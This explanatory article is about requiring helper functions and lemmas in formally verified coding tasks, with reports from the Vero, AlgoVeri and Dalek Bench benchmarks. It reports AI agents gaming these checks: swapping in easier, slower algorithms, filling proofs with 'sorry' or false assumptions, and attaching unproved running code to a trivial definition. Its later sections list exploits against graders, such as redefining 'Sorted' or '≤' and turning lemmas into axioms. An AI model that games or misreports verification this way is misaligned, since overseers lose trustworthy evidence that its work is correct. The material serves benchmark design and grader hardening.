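# Required helper functions and lemmas in verified algorithm tasks

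## What does a formal specification leave open about an algorithm?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise mathematical statement of what it must do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only some. Few software projects have such proofs because they take so much labour. Researchers now give an AI agent the mathematical statement and have it write both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, for which they assembled 12,504 formal statements to test it on.

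Some verified algorithm tasks ask for a particular algorithm, such as quicksort, but the formal specification usually fixes only the result. A bubble sort with a valid proof would also satisfy it. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found agents writing simpler programs in place of algorithms that are hard to verify. A task author can respond by requiring named pieces of the intended algorithm, each with properties that the agent must prove. Whether this works depends on what each part of a verified program can constrain.

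### Specification, implementation and proof

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. Sorting needs two postconditions. The output must be in ascending order, and it must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times. Both are necessary, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

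Here is a sorting program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
{
  if |s| == 0 { return s; }
  assert s == [s[0]] + s[1..];
  var rest := Sort(s[1..]);
  r := Insert(s[0], rest);
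}
```

Everything above the opening brace of `Sort` belongs to the specification. The keyword `ensures` marks a postcondition, `|s|` is the length of the sequence `s`, and a multiset is a set that keeps track of repeats. The body holds the implementation, which is the code that runs. It is an insertion sort, which removes the first number, sorts the rest, and puts the number back where it belongs. The `assert` line is part of the proof and does nothing at run time. It states that a sequence equals its first element followed by the remainder, a fact the checker may need in order to match the two multisets.

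`Insert` is a helper function, meaning a sub-function that the main function calls:

```dafny
method Insert(x: int, t: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(t)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(t) + multiset{x}
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < |t| && t[i] < x
    invariant 0 <= i <= |t|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> t[k] < x
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert t == t[..i] + t[i..];
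  r := t[..i] + [x] + t[i..];
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines state the precondition and postcondition of `Insert`, which together form its contract. When Dafny checks `Sort`, it uses this contract and ignores the loop inside `Insert`. Dafny's getting-started guide gives the example of a method `Abs` that is meant to compute absolute values but whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A caller cannot prove that `Abs(3)` equals 3, although the code returns 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. An exception is what Dafny calls a `function`, whose body is a single expression that stays visible to callers.

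So a helper's contract has the same limitation as the whole program's specification. It constrains results, and any body that produces those results satisfies the contract.

### Two kinds of verifier

A verifier is a tool that accepts or rejects a program with its proof. Dafny is one, and Verus is another, for programs in the systems language Rust. Both translate the code and its annotations into logical formulas and pass these to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs about objects such as integers and arrays.

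Loops are the usual obstacle, since a solver cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of passes. The programmer supplies loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. In `Insert`, the second invariant is that every element already passed over is smaller than `x`. This and the order of `t` are why `x` fits at position `i`. An `assert` is a smaller hint, a fact for the solver to prove at one point and then use. If the solver fails, the program may be wrong, or the solver may have missed a proof that it is right. Induction is a common difficulty. According to the Verus guide, SMT solvers usually cannot do induction unaided, and the programmer writes an inductive proof as a recursive function whose postcondition is the induction hypothesis.

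Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a programming language. The author has to construct the proof, normally with commands called tactics that transform the goal step by step until nothing remains to prove. Each tactic produces a piece of a formal proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks the term, which is all it does according to the Lean reference manual. A faulty tactic therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted. Dafny users, by contrast, have to trust the solver, which is a large program.

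The extra explicitness makes verified programs harder to produce, though how much harder depends on the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, wrote matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash produced programs that passed the verifier for 56% of the algorithms in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 9% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex also did best in Dafny, at 49%, but did better in Lean (23%) than in Verus (14%).

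### Lemmas and stubs

A lemma is an intermediate statement that an author proves separately and then uses in a larger proof. In Dafny it looks like a method with a contract, and the compiler erases it from the finished program. Quicksort, for example, picks one element as a pivot, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, sorts each group and joins the results. The join needs a justification along these lines:

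```dafny
lemma JoinSorted(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(a) && Sorted(b)
  requires forall x, y :: x in a && y in b ==> x <= y
  ensures Sorted(a + b)
{
  // the proof goes here
}
```

A lemma's statement is useful before anyone has proved it. Dafny's *Lemmas and Induction* works through a search routine that skips parts of an array. It first states a lemma that the skipped parts contain no zero, leaves the lemma's body empty, and calls the lemma from the routine. Dafny then accepts the routine and reports an error only for the lemma. This confirms that the lemma is the right one to prove, and the proof can be written later, by someone else if necessary.

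A declaration with its body or proof taken out is a stub. Lean marks the hole with the word `sorry`:

```lean
def merge (xs ys : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem merge_sorted (xs ys : List Nat)
    (hx : xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)) (hy : ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)) :
    (merge xs ys).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  sorry
```

The first `sorry` stands for missing code and the second for a missing proof that merging two ordered lists gives an ordered list. In Verus, programmers often write `assume(false)` as a placeholder, since anything follows from a false assumption. Vericoding tasks are built from such stubs. When a source included solutions, Bursuc and colleagues deleted the main implementation and the proofs and left holes for the agent to fill. They also deleted the helper lemmas, so the agent could choose its own.

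### One specification, many sorts

The two postconditions of `Sort` don't refer to insertion, so other sorting algorithms can meet them too. Bubble sort swaps out-of-order neighbours until none are left, merge sort sorts each half of the list and merges the results, and quicksort partitions around a pivot. All three meet the specification because they only move elements around and stop with them in order. Princeton University's *Sort*, a chapter of a course text for the prover Coq, defines "is a sorting algorithm" as a property of any function from lists to lists whose output is always a sorted permutation of its input. *Merge Sort with Leftovers, Correctly* (2024), a tutorial for another proof checker, gives merge sort the same specification already used for insertion sort. *Deriving sorting algorithms via abductive logic program transformation* (2018) starts from the idea of an ordered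 permutation and derives a cubic-time sort, several quadratic ones and an *n* log *n* one.

Specifications for problems other than sorting can also leave the choice of algorithm open. Zhao and colleagues include a task on the Edmonds–Karp algorithm, which finds the maximum flow a network can carry from one node to another. The Dafny specification has dozens of lines on capacities, conservation of flow and optimality, and its postcondition requires that a maximal flow with the returned value exist. Any correct maximum-flow algorithm satisfies this postcondition. The name Edmonds–Karp appears once in the file, in a comment where the code should go.

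This freedom differs from an error in the specification, although such errors are fairly common. Dafny's introductory page on selection sort seems to contain one. Its predicate for an ordered array compares neighbours only when `0 < left <= i < right`, where `left` is the start of the range, but the page applies it with `left` equal to 0. The condition is therefore never true, so the predicate holds for every array, and a method that did nothing would satisfy the final specification. The page also notes that one of its invariants is unnecessary. Fixing the predicate would rule out the method that does nothing but would still allow bubble sort, which does sort the array.

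A specification that leaves the method open suits most users. Someone who calls a sorting routine wants sorted data, and a programmer can replace a slow routine with a fast one without affecting any caller. This becomes a problem when the task is about the algorithm itself, as in a test of whether an agent can verify quicksort. The request for quicksort then appears only in the English description, which the verifier does not read.

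### Why some sorts are easier to prove

The substitution matters partly because some sorts take more effort to verify than others. Insertion sort on lists is about the easiest. In University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a set of course notes for Dafny, the proof uses two lemmas, one showing that insertion keeps an ordered list ordered and the other that it changes the count of each element correctly. Dafny proves both by automatic induction, so their bodies are empty. The notes leave merge sort as an exercise for curious readers.

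Merge sort requires several extra proofs. Insertion sort calls itself on the tail of the list, and provers can immediately verify that this recursion ends. Merge sort calls itself on two halves computed by a separate function. Lean's *More Inequalities* shows Lean rejecting the definition for this reason, and the author must then prove that each half is shorter than the whole. The proof must also cover the split itself. A merge sort proof published on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, includes lemmas that counts add up when two lists are joined and that the two pieces of a split contain what the original did. The main lemma, that merging preserves order, is then proved by strong induction and a four-way case analysis.

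A correctness proof for quicksort must show that, after the recursive calls, every element in the left part is still no larger than the pivot. This holds because sorting only permutes elements, so the proof of order depends on the proof of permutation. In merge sort, order can be proved independently. Bubble sort's swaps make the permutation proof almost trivial, and the remaining work is to establish the invariant that the tail of the array is sorted and no earlier element is larger than any element in it.

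Slower algorithms are not always easier to verify. Filliâtre, in *Insertion sort (arrays)*, reports that on arrays insertion sort is harder to verify than some more efficient sorts. The usual version holds one element aside while it shifts others to the right, so partway through the loop the array has an extra copy of one value and is missing another. The invariant has to describe the array as it would be if the missing element were put back. A version that swaps neighbours runs slower but has simpler invariants. The wording of the specification also affects the difficulty. Princeton University's chapter defines sortedness in two equivalent ways, one comparing neighbours and the other comparing elements at any two positions, and insertion sort is much harder to prove correct directly from the second. An agent looking for the acceptable program that takes the least work will therefore not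 always pick the same one, but it will often find one that takes less work than the algorithm in the description.

### Requiring the pieces

An author can require a particular algorithm by putting part of it into the formal task. For merge sort, the author adds a stub for `merge` with its contract, and perhaps the lemma `merge_sorted`. For quicksort, the author adds a partition routine and a lemma such as `JoinSorted`. The agent fills in the bodies and proofs but may not change the names, types or statements. These compulsory helper functions and lemma statements form a required decomposition, and a grader can check mechanically that a submission contains them.

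The requirement must meet three criteria. First, it must exclude substitutes, so that an agent cannot satisfy it and still submit an easier algorithm. This is hard because the boundaries between algorithms are not sharp. Insertion sort, for example, is merge sort with a split that always takes off a single element. Second, the requirement must admit correct variants. A quicksort that partitions into three groups, with the elements equal to the pivot in the middle, is still quicksort, but a grader that insists on two groups would reject it. Third, the requirement must not reveal the solution. Finding the right intermediate statements is a large share of the work in a verification proof, and the agent no longer has to discover any lemma that the author writes down. These criteria conflict, because a more detailed decomposition tends to exclude both more substitutes and more legitimate variants,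 and it reveals more of the proof.

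## Do agents replace the requested algorithm when they are free to choose?

Two benchmarks from 2026 show in different ways that agents sometimes replace the requested algorithm. Vero (Ye et al.) gave agents the same specifications twice, once with a finished program to verify and once with the freedom to write their own. AlgoVeri (Zhao et al.) named an algorithm in English, let the agent write any program that would pass the verifier, and then used a language model to check which algorithm the agent had written.

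### Vero's two modes

Vero consists of 43 Lean projects that Ye and colleagues translated from existing software. Thirty come from Python libraries and 13 from projects written in Dafny, Verus or Coq. They cover subjects from linked lists to cryptography and smart contracts, and contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. Each specification is a statement about a project's functions, without fixing how they are implemented. In a small example about a bank ledger, the statement is that a new account has a balance of zero. An agent can prove this about the curators' functions or about its own.

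In proof-only mode, the agent receives a reference implementation and has to prove that it meets every specification. In code-and-proof mode, the agent receives the same function types and specifications, but writes the functions itself and proves that they meet the specifications. A project counts as solved only when the agent has proved all of its specifications. The agents were GPT-5.5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each had 90 minutes per project and could run Lean any number of times.

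| Agent | Projects solved with its own code | Projects solved with the reference code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Overall, the freedom to choose did not help. Across 172 combinations of an agent and a project, the four agents produced 39 solutions with their own code and 43 with the reference code. The two modes often succeeded on different combinations: 26 were solved both ways, 13 only with the agent's own code and 17 only with the reference code. Ten projects remained unsolved by all four agents in both modes.

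Ye and colleagues then read the agents' programs, focusing on projects that an agent had solved only with its own code. They found at least five cases in which the agent had used a different algorithm from the reference. In those five, the agents proved all 250 specifications about their own code, but only 201 about the reference code. Three of the five come from one project, munkres.

### Munkres: trying every assignment

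The Python library munkres solves the assignment problem. Given the cost of each worker doing each job, it assigns every worker one job so that the total cost is as low as possible. Here is a small case:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Worker 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Worker 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Of the six possible assignments, the lowest total is 8, with job B going to worker 1, job A to worker 2 and job C to worker 3.

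The reference implementation uses the Hungarian algorithm, which starts by subtracting each row's smallest entry from the whole row. Every assignment uses exactly one entry per row, so the totals of all six possible assignments fall by the same amount (2 + 1 + 3 = 6), and the optimal assignment doesn't change. No entry is now negative, so an assignment consisting only of zeros must be optimal. This table doesn't have one yet, because workers 1 and 2 both have their only zero under job B, so the algorithm shifts further amounts between rows and columns to create new zeros. It "stars" the zeros it has provisionally chosen, "primes" others that might replace them, and covers certain rows and columns to keep track of where to look next. It stops when every row and every column has a starred zero.

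This takes 409 lines in Lean. The program is a state machine with six states and 38 auxiliary definitions, and a fixed step limit guarantees that it terminates. To prove the answer optimal, an agent needs an invariant that connects the stars, primes, covers and altered costs to the original problem at every step.

GPT-5.5 at both effort levels and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided all of this. Each wrote a 164-line program that lists every permutation of the jobs and keeps the cheapest. In simplified form, the search looks like this:

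```lean
def cheapest (cost : List Nat → Nat) (best : List Nat) :
    List (List Nat) → List Nat
  | [] => best
  | p :: ps =>
    if cost p < cost best then cheapest cost p ps
    else cheapest cost best ps
```

The main lemma, proved by induction on the list, is that the result has a cost no higher than that of `best` or any candidate in the list. If the list is empty, the result is `best`. Otherwise, the function compares `best` with the next candidate and continues with whichever has the lower cost. By the induction hypothesis, the final result costs no more than the one kept, and so no more than either. The agent must also prove that its list contains every permutation, again by induction on lists. The proofs don't involve a state machine, and the program nearly restates the specification.

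The price is running time. Three workers have 6 possible assignments, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion.

In proof-only mode, every agent proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications, which concern structural properties that don't depend on how the program searches. The seven they missed concern optimality and bounds on the total cost. With the permutation search, three of the four agents proved all 19, while Sonnet 5 proved only 7 with its own code. This is strong evidence that changing the algorithm enabled the three agents to prove the remaining seven, since each made the same change and gained the same specifications.

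### Library routines and linear scans

In the other two cases the agent called a library routine. Lean's standard library has a function `List.mergeSort` and proofs that its output is a sorted permutation of its input. In the linked_list project, the curators had written their own recursive function to merge lists. Claude Sonnet 5 replaced it with a call to `List.mergeSort` and could then use the library's proofs. It proved all 109 specifications for this version, compared with 81 for the reference code.

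Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved all 109 specifications about the reference code as well, so a stronger agent could work with the curators' definition. Each figure comes from a single run, and 28 specifications is a lot to attribute to one function, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

In the sequences project, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort used the same library routine for a function that was supposed to be a merge sort. This is barely a substitution, since the program still runs a merge sort, but one that somebody else had already verified. It also gained nothing, because the agent proved all 84 of the project's specifications in both modes. The whole difference between 250 and 201 specifications therefore comes from munkres (21) and linked_list (28).

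Ye and colleagues separately describe a sixth case, the Python library sortedcontainers, which keeps collections in order. Its reference code uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where an item could be. The proof needs an invariant relating that range to the order of the list, and no agent found a complete one. When GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort wrote its own code, it scanned the list from the front and built it by insertion sort. Both functions recurse on the list, so ordinary induction was enough, and the agent proved all 49 specifications instead of the 24 it proved with the reference code. However, scanning a list of a million items may take a million comparisons, while binary search takes about 20.

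At least five of the 13 combinations that an agent solved only with its own code involved a substitution: three for munkres and one each for linked_list and sortedcontainers. This is not a substitution rate for Vero as a whole, because the audit concentrated on these 13 and provides little information about the 26 that agents solved both ways or the many they never finished. An agent that switched to an easier algorithm and still ran out of time would not be counted among the 13.

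### When writing the code made things worse

Most of the 17 combinations that had the opposite result ended with specifications the agent had never attempted. Writing the program takes time, and some agents had little to spare. Half an hour into a typical code-and-proof run, Opus 4.8 had written 195 lines of proof, and it wrote most of the rest in the last 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort already had 833 lines after two minutes. Six of the 17 combinations involved GPT-5.5 at this effort level, and it fell short by one to four specifications in each.

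An agent writing its own code can also break the project. In proof-only mode everything compiles from the start. In code-and-proof mode, a single module that fails to compile reduces the score for the whole project to zero, which happened in seven runs. Opus 4.8 left three functions empty in a project on Huffman coding, a method of data compression, and scored 0 out of 127. It had proved 116 specifications about the reference code. (This isn't one of the 17, because 116 is not a full solution either.)

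Agents also seldom revised the program when a proof got stuck. On galoistools, a library for polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a small function that the specifications also use. It then tried to prove that the two versions always agree, and attempts at this lemma appear in 16 scratch files. Copying the definition would have made the lemma immediate. Across the benchmark, the agents' programs typically reached their final size in the first half of the run, while the proofs kept growing until the end. An agent that picks an easier algorithm therefore probably does so early, when it first plans the program.

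### AlgoVeri's judge

Ye and colleagues treat the permutation search as a legitimate solution because it meets every specification in the project. AlgoVeri's 77 tasks are nominally stricter, since each includes an English description of the algorithm to implement. The formal file fixes some definitions and the main function's specification, but it leaves empty sections where the agent may write any helper functions and lemmas. For example, the quicksort description calls for a partition function, but the file contains no stub for one.

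Several tasks differ only in the algorithm they request. The linear search and binary search tasks both require finding the first position in a sorted sequence whose element is at least the target. Two other tasks involve computing powers, one by repeated multiplication and the other by repeated squaring. They use the same mathematical definition of a power, so a plain multiplication loop computes the right answer for both.

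Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second check. When a program passes the verifier, a language model receives the English description and the program, writes an analysis, and answers yes or no. Its instructions give the example of a student who submits a bubble sort when the description requires quicksort. The instructions also require it to reject calls to built-in sorting functions and tricks such as `sorry`, empty function bodies and calls to verified functions whose code is missing.

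| Model | Verifier | Passed the verifier | Also passed the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Dafny | 55.84% | 40.26% | 12 of 43 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verus | 25.97% | 24.68% | 1 of 20 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Lean | 9.09% | 7.79% | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 49.35% | 42.86% | 5 of 38 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 14.29% | 11.69% | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 23.38% | 11.69% | 9 of 18 |

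The percentages are shares of the 77 tasks, and the last column gives the corresponding numbers of programs. The judge rejected more than a quarter of Gemini-3 Flash's verified Dafny programs and half of GPT-5.3 Codex's verified Lean programs. It rejected very few verified Verus programs, perhaps because the programs that passed Verus were mostly for simple tasks, where no easier algorithm is available.

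The model also matters a great deal. With ten attempts per task in Dafny, Qwen3-Next-80B produced verified programs for 27 tasks, and the judge rejected only one of them. Devstral-2 produced verified programs for 26, and the judge rejected 12. Both models had the same tasks and verifier, so the specifications alone can't explain the difference.

### Union-find without path compression

Zhao and colleagues give union-find as an example of an easier algorithm. Union-find is a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group. Every item points to a parent, and the item at the top, the root, represents the group. To find an item's group, the program follows the pointers up to the root. To merge two groups, it makes one root point to the other.

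Suppose that 5 points to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to the root, 1. Finding the group of 5 takes four steps each time. Path compression shortens later lookups without changing the answer, which is 1. After the program reaches the root, it makes every item it passed point directly to 1, so the next lookup takes one step.

A specification that describes only the groups therefore cannot require compression. Leaving compression out makes the proof much easier, because a plain lookup only reads the structure. If lookups also change pointers, the agent has to prove that every item still leads to the same root after each change and that the new pointers never form a loop.

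The agent implemented a real version of union-find and proved it correct, and nothing in the code looks like an attempt to deceive. A reader can tell that a part is missing only from the English description.

### What the rejections contain

The fall in AlgoVeri's pass rates reflects both algorithm substitution and proof cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that some programs that passed the verifier used simpler algorithms, such as union-find without compression. In others, the agent used `sorry` or assumed a contradiction so that the verifier would accept an unproved program. The judge removes both kinds, and the nine Lean programs that it rejected from GPT-5.3 Codex could be mostly substitution or mostly cheating.

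The judge can also wrongly reject an unusual but faithful implementation, or accept a substitute with a convincing function name. *AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for code generation without proofs, uses a language model's classification only as a hint. A program passes only if its code contains structural evidence of the expected algorithm. A separate check runs the program on inputs of increasing size to estimate how its running time grows. A task author can also combine a judge with required helper functions.

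An experiment in *WybeCoder* suggests that large drops of this kind also occur outside AlgoVeri. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write imperative programs, which use loops and changing variables, in a verification framework built on Lean. These programs can call any ordinary Lean function, so an agent could write a purely functional solution and wrap it in a one-line imperative method. With no guard against this, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks in the Verina benchmark. The figure fell to 51.9% once a language-model judge checked that programs were really imperative. Gloeckle and colleagues reviewed the remaining programs by hand and found them properly imperative. Their review supports the judge's acceptances but can't show how many imperative programs the judge wrongly rejected.

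They also report a smaller evasion, in which an agent used the library's `push` operation to update an array although the description required it to move elements. When they requested a sorting algorithm by name, models often managed insertion, selection and bubble sort but failed on in-place quicksort, imperative merge sort and heapsort.

Explicit instructions may keep agents to the requested algorithm. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents sometimes met the specifications in Verina and AlgoVeri with exponential-time programs. They added a sentence to each task stating the expected strategy or running time, and counted a task as solved only if the program followed it. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.1% of AlgoVeri's tasks in Lean, compared with 11.69% for GPT-5.3 Codex with the judge. The models, budgets and methods all differ, so the increase can't be attributed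 to the instruction. The result does show that agents can often verify the requested algorithm in Lean when they have to.

### When a substitute is a fault

Choosing a program partly because it is easy to verify is normal and often good practice. Li and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list. One version takes the larger of the first number and the maximum of the rest, and its proof follows the specification case by case. Another keeps a running maximum, and its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value. Both take time proportional to the length of the list, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the version with the easier proof.

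The library call in linked_list is defensible for similar reasons, since there is little point in rewriting an already verified routine. AlgoVeri's judge would reject the same call, because the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can verify an algorithm from scratch.

The loss of speed is harder to excuse. A permutation search that can handle five workers is far too slow for fifty, and people use sortedcontainers because its lookups are fast. In these cases the agent's proof is valid, but few users of the original library would want the program. The substitution also makes the score misleading as a measure of verification skill, because it appears to show that the agent can prove the Hungarian algorithm correct when the agent has only proved an exhaustive search correct.

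Some cases are hard to classify, such as AlgoVeri's task of deleting from a left-leaning red-black tree, a search tree that colours its nodes to stay balanced. The description calls for the standard method, which repairs the tree locally on the way to the deleted item. Li and colleagues report that an agent using this method wrote 6,344 lines without completing the proof. Their own system listed the tree's values, removed one and built a new tree from the rest, which took 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes. They count the task as solved, but a judge applying the original description could reasonably reject the solution, because rebuilding the whole tree loses the fast deletion that the structure is meant to provide.

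All of these substitutes come with a valid proof about the code that runs. Ye and colleagues found a more serious case on a shortest-path library while developing Vero. An agent defined its function as "the cost that satisfies the specification, if there is one". Lean allows this definition in proofs, but no computer can run it, so the agent attached a real shortest-path algorithm for Lean to run instead. The proofs were trivial and did not cover that algorithm. The submission gave the same answers as the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the problem. Vero's grader now rejects any submission that attaches separate running code in this way.

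That rule does not affect the linear scan in sortedcontainers, because the agent proved properties of the same code that runs. To exclude the scan formally, a specification would have to limit the number of steps. Ye and colleagues point out that this requires a mathematical model of running time, which the original repositories do not include.

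## How are required helpers and lemmas written into a task and checked?

A required decomposition usually starts from a solution that the task author already has. The author picks the parts that characterise the intended algorithm and turns them into stubs. For merge sort in Lean, the resulting file could look like this:

```lean
def Sorted (xs : List Nat) : Prop := xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def merge (xs ys : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

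theorem merge_sorted (xs ys : List Nat)
    (hx : Sorted xs) (hy : Sorted ys) : Sorted (merge xs ys) := sorry

theorem merge_perm (xs ys : List Nat) :
    (merge xs ys).Perm (xs ++ ys) := sorry

def mergeSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem mergeSort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    Sorted (mergeSort xs) ∧ (mergeSort xs).Perm xs := sorry
```

The agent fills in the stubs and may add functions and lemmas of its own, which the proof of `merge_sorted` will probably need. `Sorted` is given in full, and the agent may not change it, because changing it would change what the other statements mean. The grader keeps the author's original and compares the submission with it.

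An agent that submits an insertion sort now also has to write and verify a merge function, so choosing the simpler algorithm saves less work.

### Free helper blocks

Several existing benchmarks give the agent an empty space for helpers instead. Bursuc and colleagues divide each task file into tagged sections. In Lean, a preamble holds the definitions that the specification needs, followed by an empty section called `vc-helpers` and then stubs for the main function and its theorem. The model returns only the text for the sections it must fill in. The benchmark's software searches this text for known cheating patterns, inserts it into the original file and runs the verifier.

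Verina has a similar block called `solution_aux`. In the Hugging Face copy of the benchmark, this block contains a one-line function `isEven` for the task of picking the even numbers out of an array, and is empty for the task on longest increasing subsequences. The Lean benchmark lean-eval, listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, puts the two kinds of material in separate files. The solver can edit `Submission.lean` and `Helpers.lean` but should not change the file with the benchmark's statement.

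In these formats the grader checks the final theorem, and helpers matter only if they contribute to it. The agent has to find its own decomposition, which tests verification skill well but doesn't constrain the algorithm. A task author can combine the two approaches by requiring `merge` and leaving a block where the agent can add whatever else it needs.

### Dalek Bench

Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, introduced Dalek Bench, a benchmark with required helper statements. It is based on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal and other production systems use. An existing verification project uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the core of the library into Lean, then proves theorems about the translated functions. Each task in the benchmark is to prove one main theorem,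 which states that a particular Rust function is correct.

Tan built the tasks in four stages:

1. An extraction pass scanned the project's Lean files and recorded their declarations.
2. A metadata pass used the compiler to find what each declaration depends on, and whether a dependency appears in a theorem's statement or only inside its proof.
3. A selection pass kept the substantive theorems and lemmas. It dropped auxiliary declarations and any that relied on an unfinished proof elsewhere in the project.
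4. An emission pass wrote each task as a small, self-contained Lean project with the files and Lean version it needs.

The metadata pass separates declarations mentioned in the main theorem's statement from theorems that appear only in its proof. Declarations in the statement have to stay, or it would no longer make sense. Theorems that appear only in the proof are steps in the argument and can become helpers. Tan selects some of these theorems, removes their proofs and gives them to the agent as goals.

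The agent works in a single file, which Tan calls a worksheet. It has the same sections as the tasks of Bursuc and colleagues, except that the helper section already contains statements, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. The definitions section is usually empty because the surrounding library supplies the code. The main theorem comes last, also without its proof. For example, the worksheet for the theorem `identity_spec` has three helper goals above the main one.

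The surrounding library already contains every helper theorem under its original name, so an agent could prove a copy in one line by citing the original. Tan therefore gives the copies new names and removes the original proofs, and the grader rejects any solution that depends on the originals. The grader also rejects solutions that use forbidden axioms, which are statements Lean would accept without proof. The agent has to prove every helper as well as the main theorem.

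The benchmark has 190 tasks and 4,933 helper goals. Helpers appear in 149 of the tasks, and the other 41 contain only the main theorem. The median is 10 helpers per task, and the maximum is 179. Many of the helpers are in a few areas of the library. The 20 tasks on curves in Montgomery form, one way of writing an elliptic curve, have a total of 1,163 helpers, while the 19 tasks on constants have five.

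Tan's preliminary results cover a fixed sample of 30 tasks, all with the older model GPT-5.3 Codex:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with error messages from Lean | 3 of 30 | $8.75 |
| The same, with tools for searching and inspecting proofs | 5 of 30 | $207.53 |
| Recursive splitting into smaller goals | 2 of 30 (partial run) | $127.51 |

The numbers are too small to rank the methods. They also don't show whether the helpers made the main theorems easier to prove, because every method used the same worksheets and Tan did not run a version without helpers. The helpers do add work, since a single unproved helper fails the task even if the main theorem is proved. Recursive splitting did much better on a different set of Lean tasks, solving 17 or 18 of 26, than on Dalek Bench, where Tan found that it often used its budget on further, unproductive subgoals.

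Dalek Bench can't measure algorithm substitution because the agent never writes the program. Its helpers constrain only the proof. In a merge sort task, the agent writes both the program and the proof, so the grader has to check both.

### What a grader has to check

There are four separate checks, and a submission can pass any three of them and fail the other.

| Check | A merge sort submission that fails it |
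|---|---|
| The declaration exists | `merge_perm` is missing |
| Its statement is unchanged | `merge_sorted` has an extra assumption that `ys` is empty |
| Its proof rests on no unproved assumption | The proof of `merge_sorted` cites a lemma that ends in `sorry` |
| The main program or proof depends on it | `mergeSort` inserts elements one at a time and never calls `merge` |

A matching name is weak evidence that a required helper or lemma exists. An agent could declare `merge_sorted` as an axiom, with the right name and statement but no proof, so the grader should also check the kind of declaration.

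Changes to a statement are a familiar problem in Dafny. When Tan trained models to write Dafny programs, a program met the strict definition of success only if every signature, precondition and postcondition matched the original. Tan's examples of violations are replacing `ensures sorted(a)` with `ensures true`, and adding `requires a.Length == 0`, which restricts the method to empty arrays. The training software compared the text of these clauses, ignoring differences in spacing.

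Comparing the clauses is not enough, because a statement's meaning also depends on the definitions it uses. Suppose an agent leaves every contract in a Dafny sorting task alone and changes only this:

```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  true
}
```

If a solution redefines `Sorted` so that every sequence counts as sorted, a `Sort` method that returns its input unchanged would pass the verifier, even though the postcondition `ensures Sorted(r)` hasn't changed. So the task author has to freeze `Sorted` too, along with any definitions it uses.

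In Lean, an agent can change a statement's meaning without editing any existing line. Rute (2025) lists several known exploits in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. One uses a local instance to change the meaning of a notation. For example, an agent could use a free helper block to redefine `≤` so that it holds between any two numbers. A later theorem that uses `≤` would look the same but require almost nothing. A grader can detect this by comparing the compiled statements, in which Lean has replaced each notation with the definition it refers to.

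A theorem can also depend on an unproved assumption indirectly, through its lemmas. Lean's editor shows a double check mark beside a proved theorem, but according to Lean's reference manual, the mark appears even if one of those lemmas contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean has three standard, harmless axioms, and an unfinished proof adds `sorryAx` to the list. The manual recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be designed to mislead, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed.

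### SafeVerify

Two tools automate most of this for Lean. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page describes a script that takes two compiled files, the author's target and the agent's submission. It first runs the declarations in both through Lean's kernel again, in case the submission used Lean's programming features to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Then, for each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. A missing lemma produces the message "declaration not found in submission", a lemma turned into an axiom produces a kind mismatch, and a reworded lemma produces a type mismatch. SafeVerify also rejects any declaration that uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

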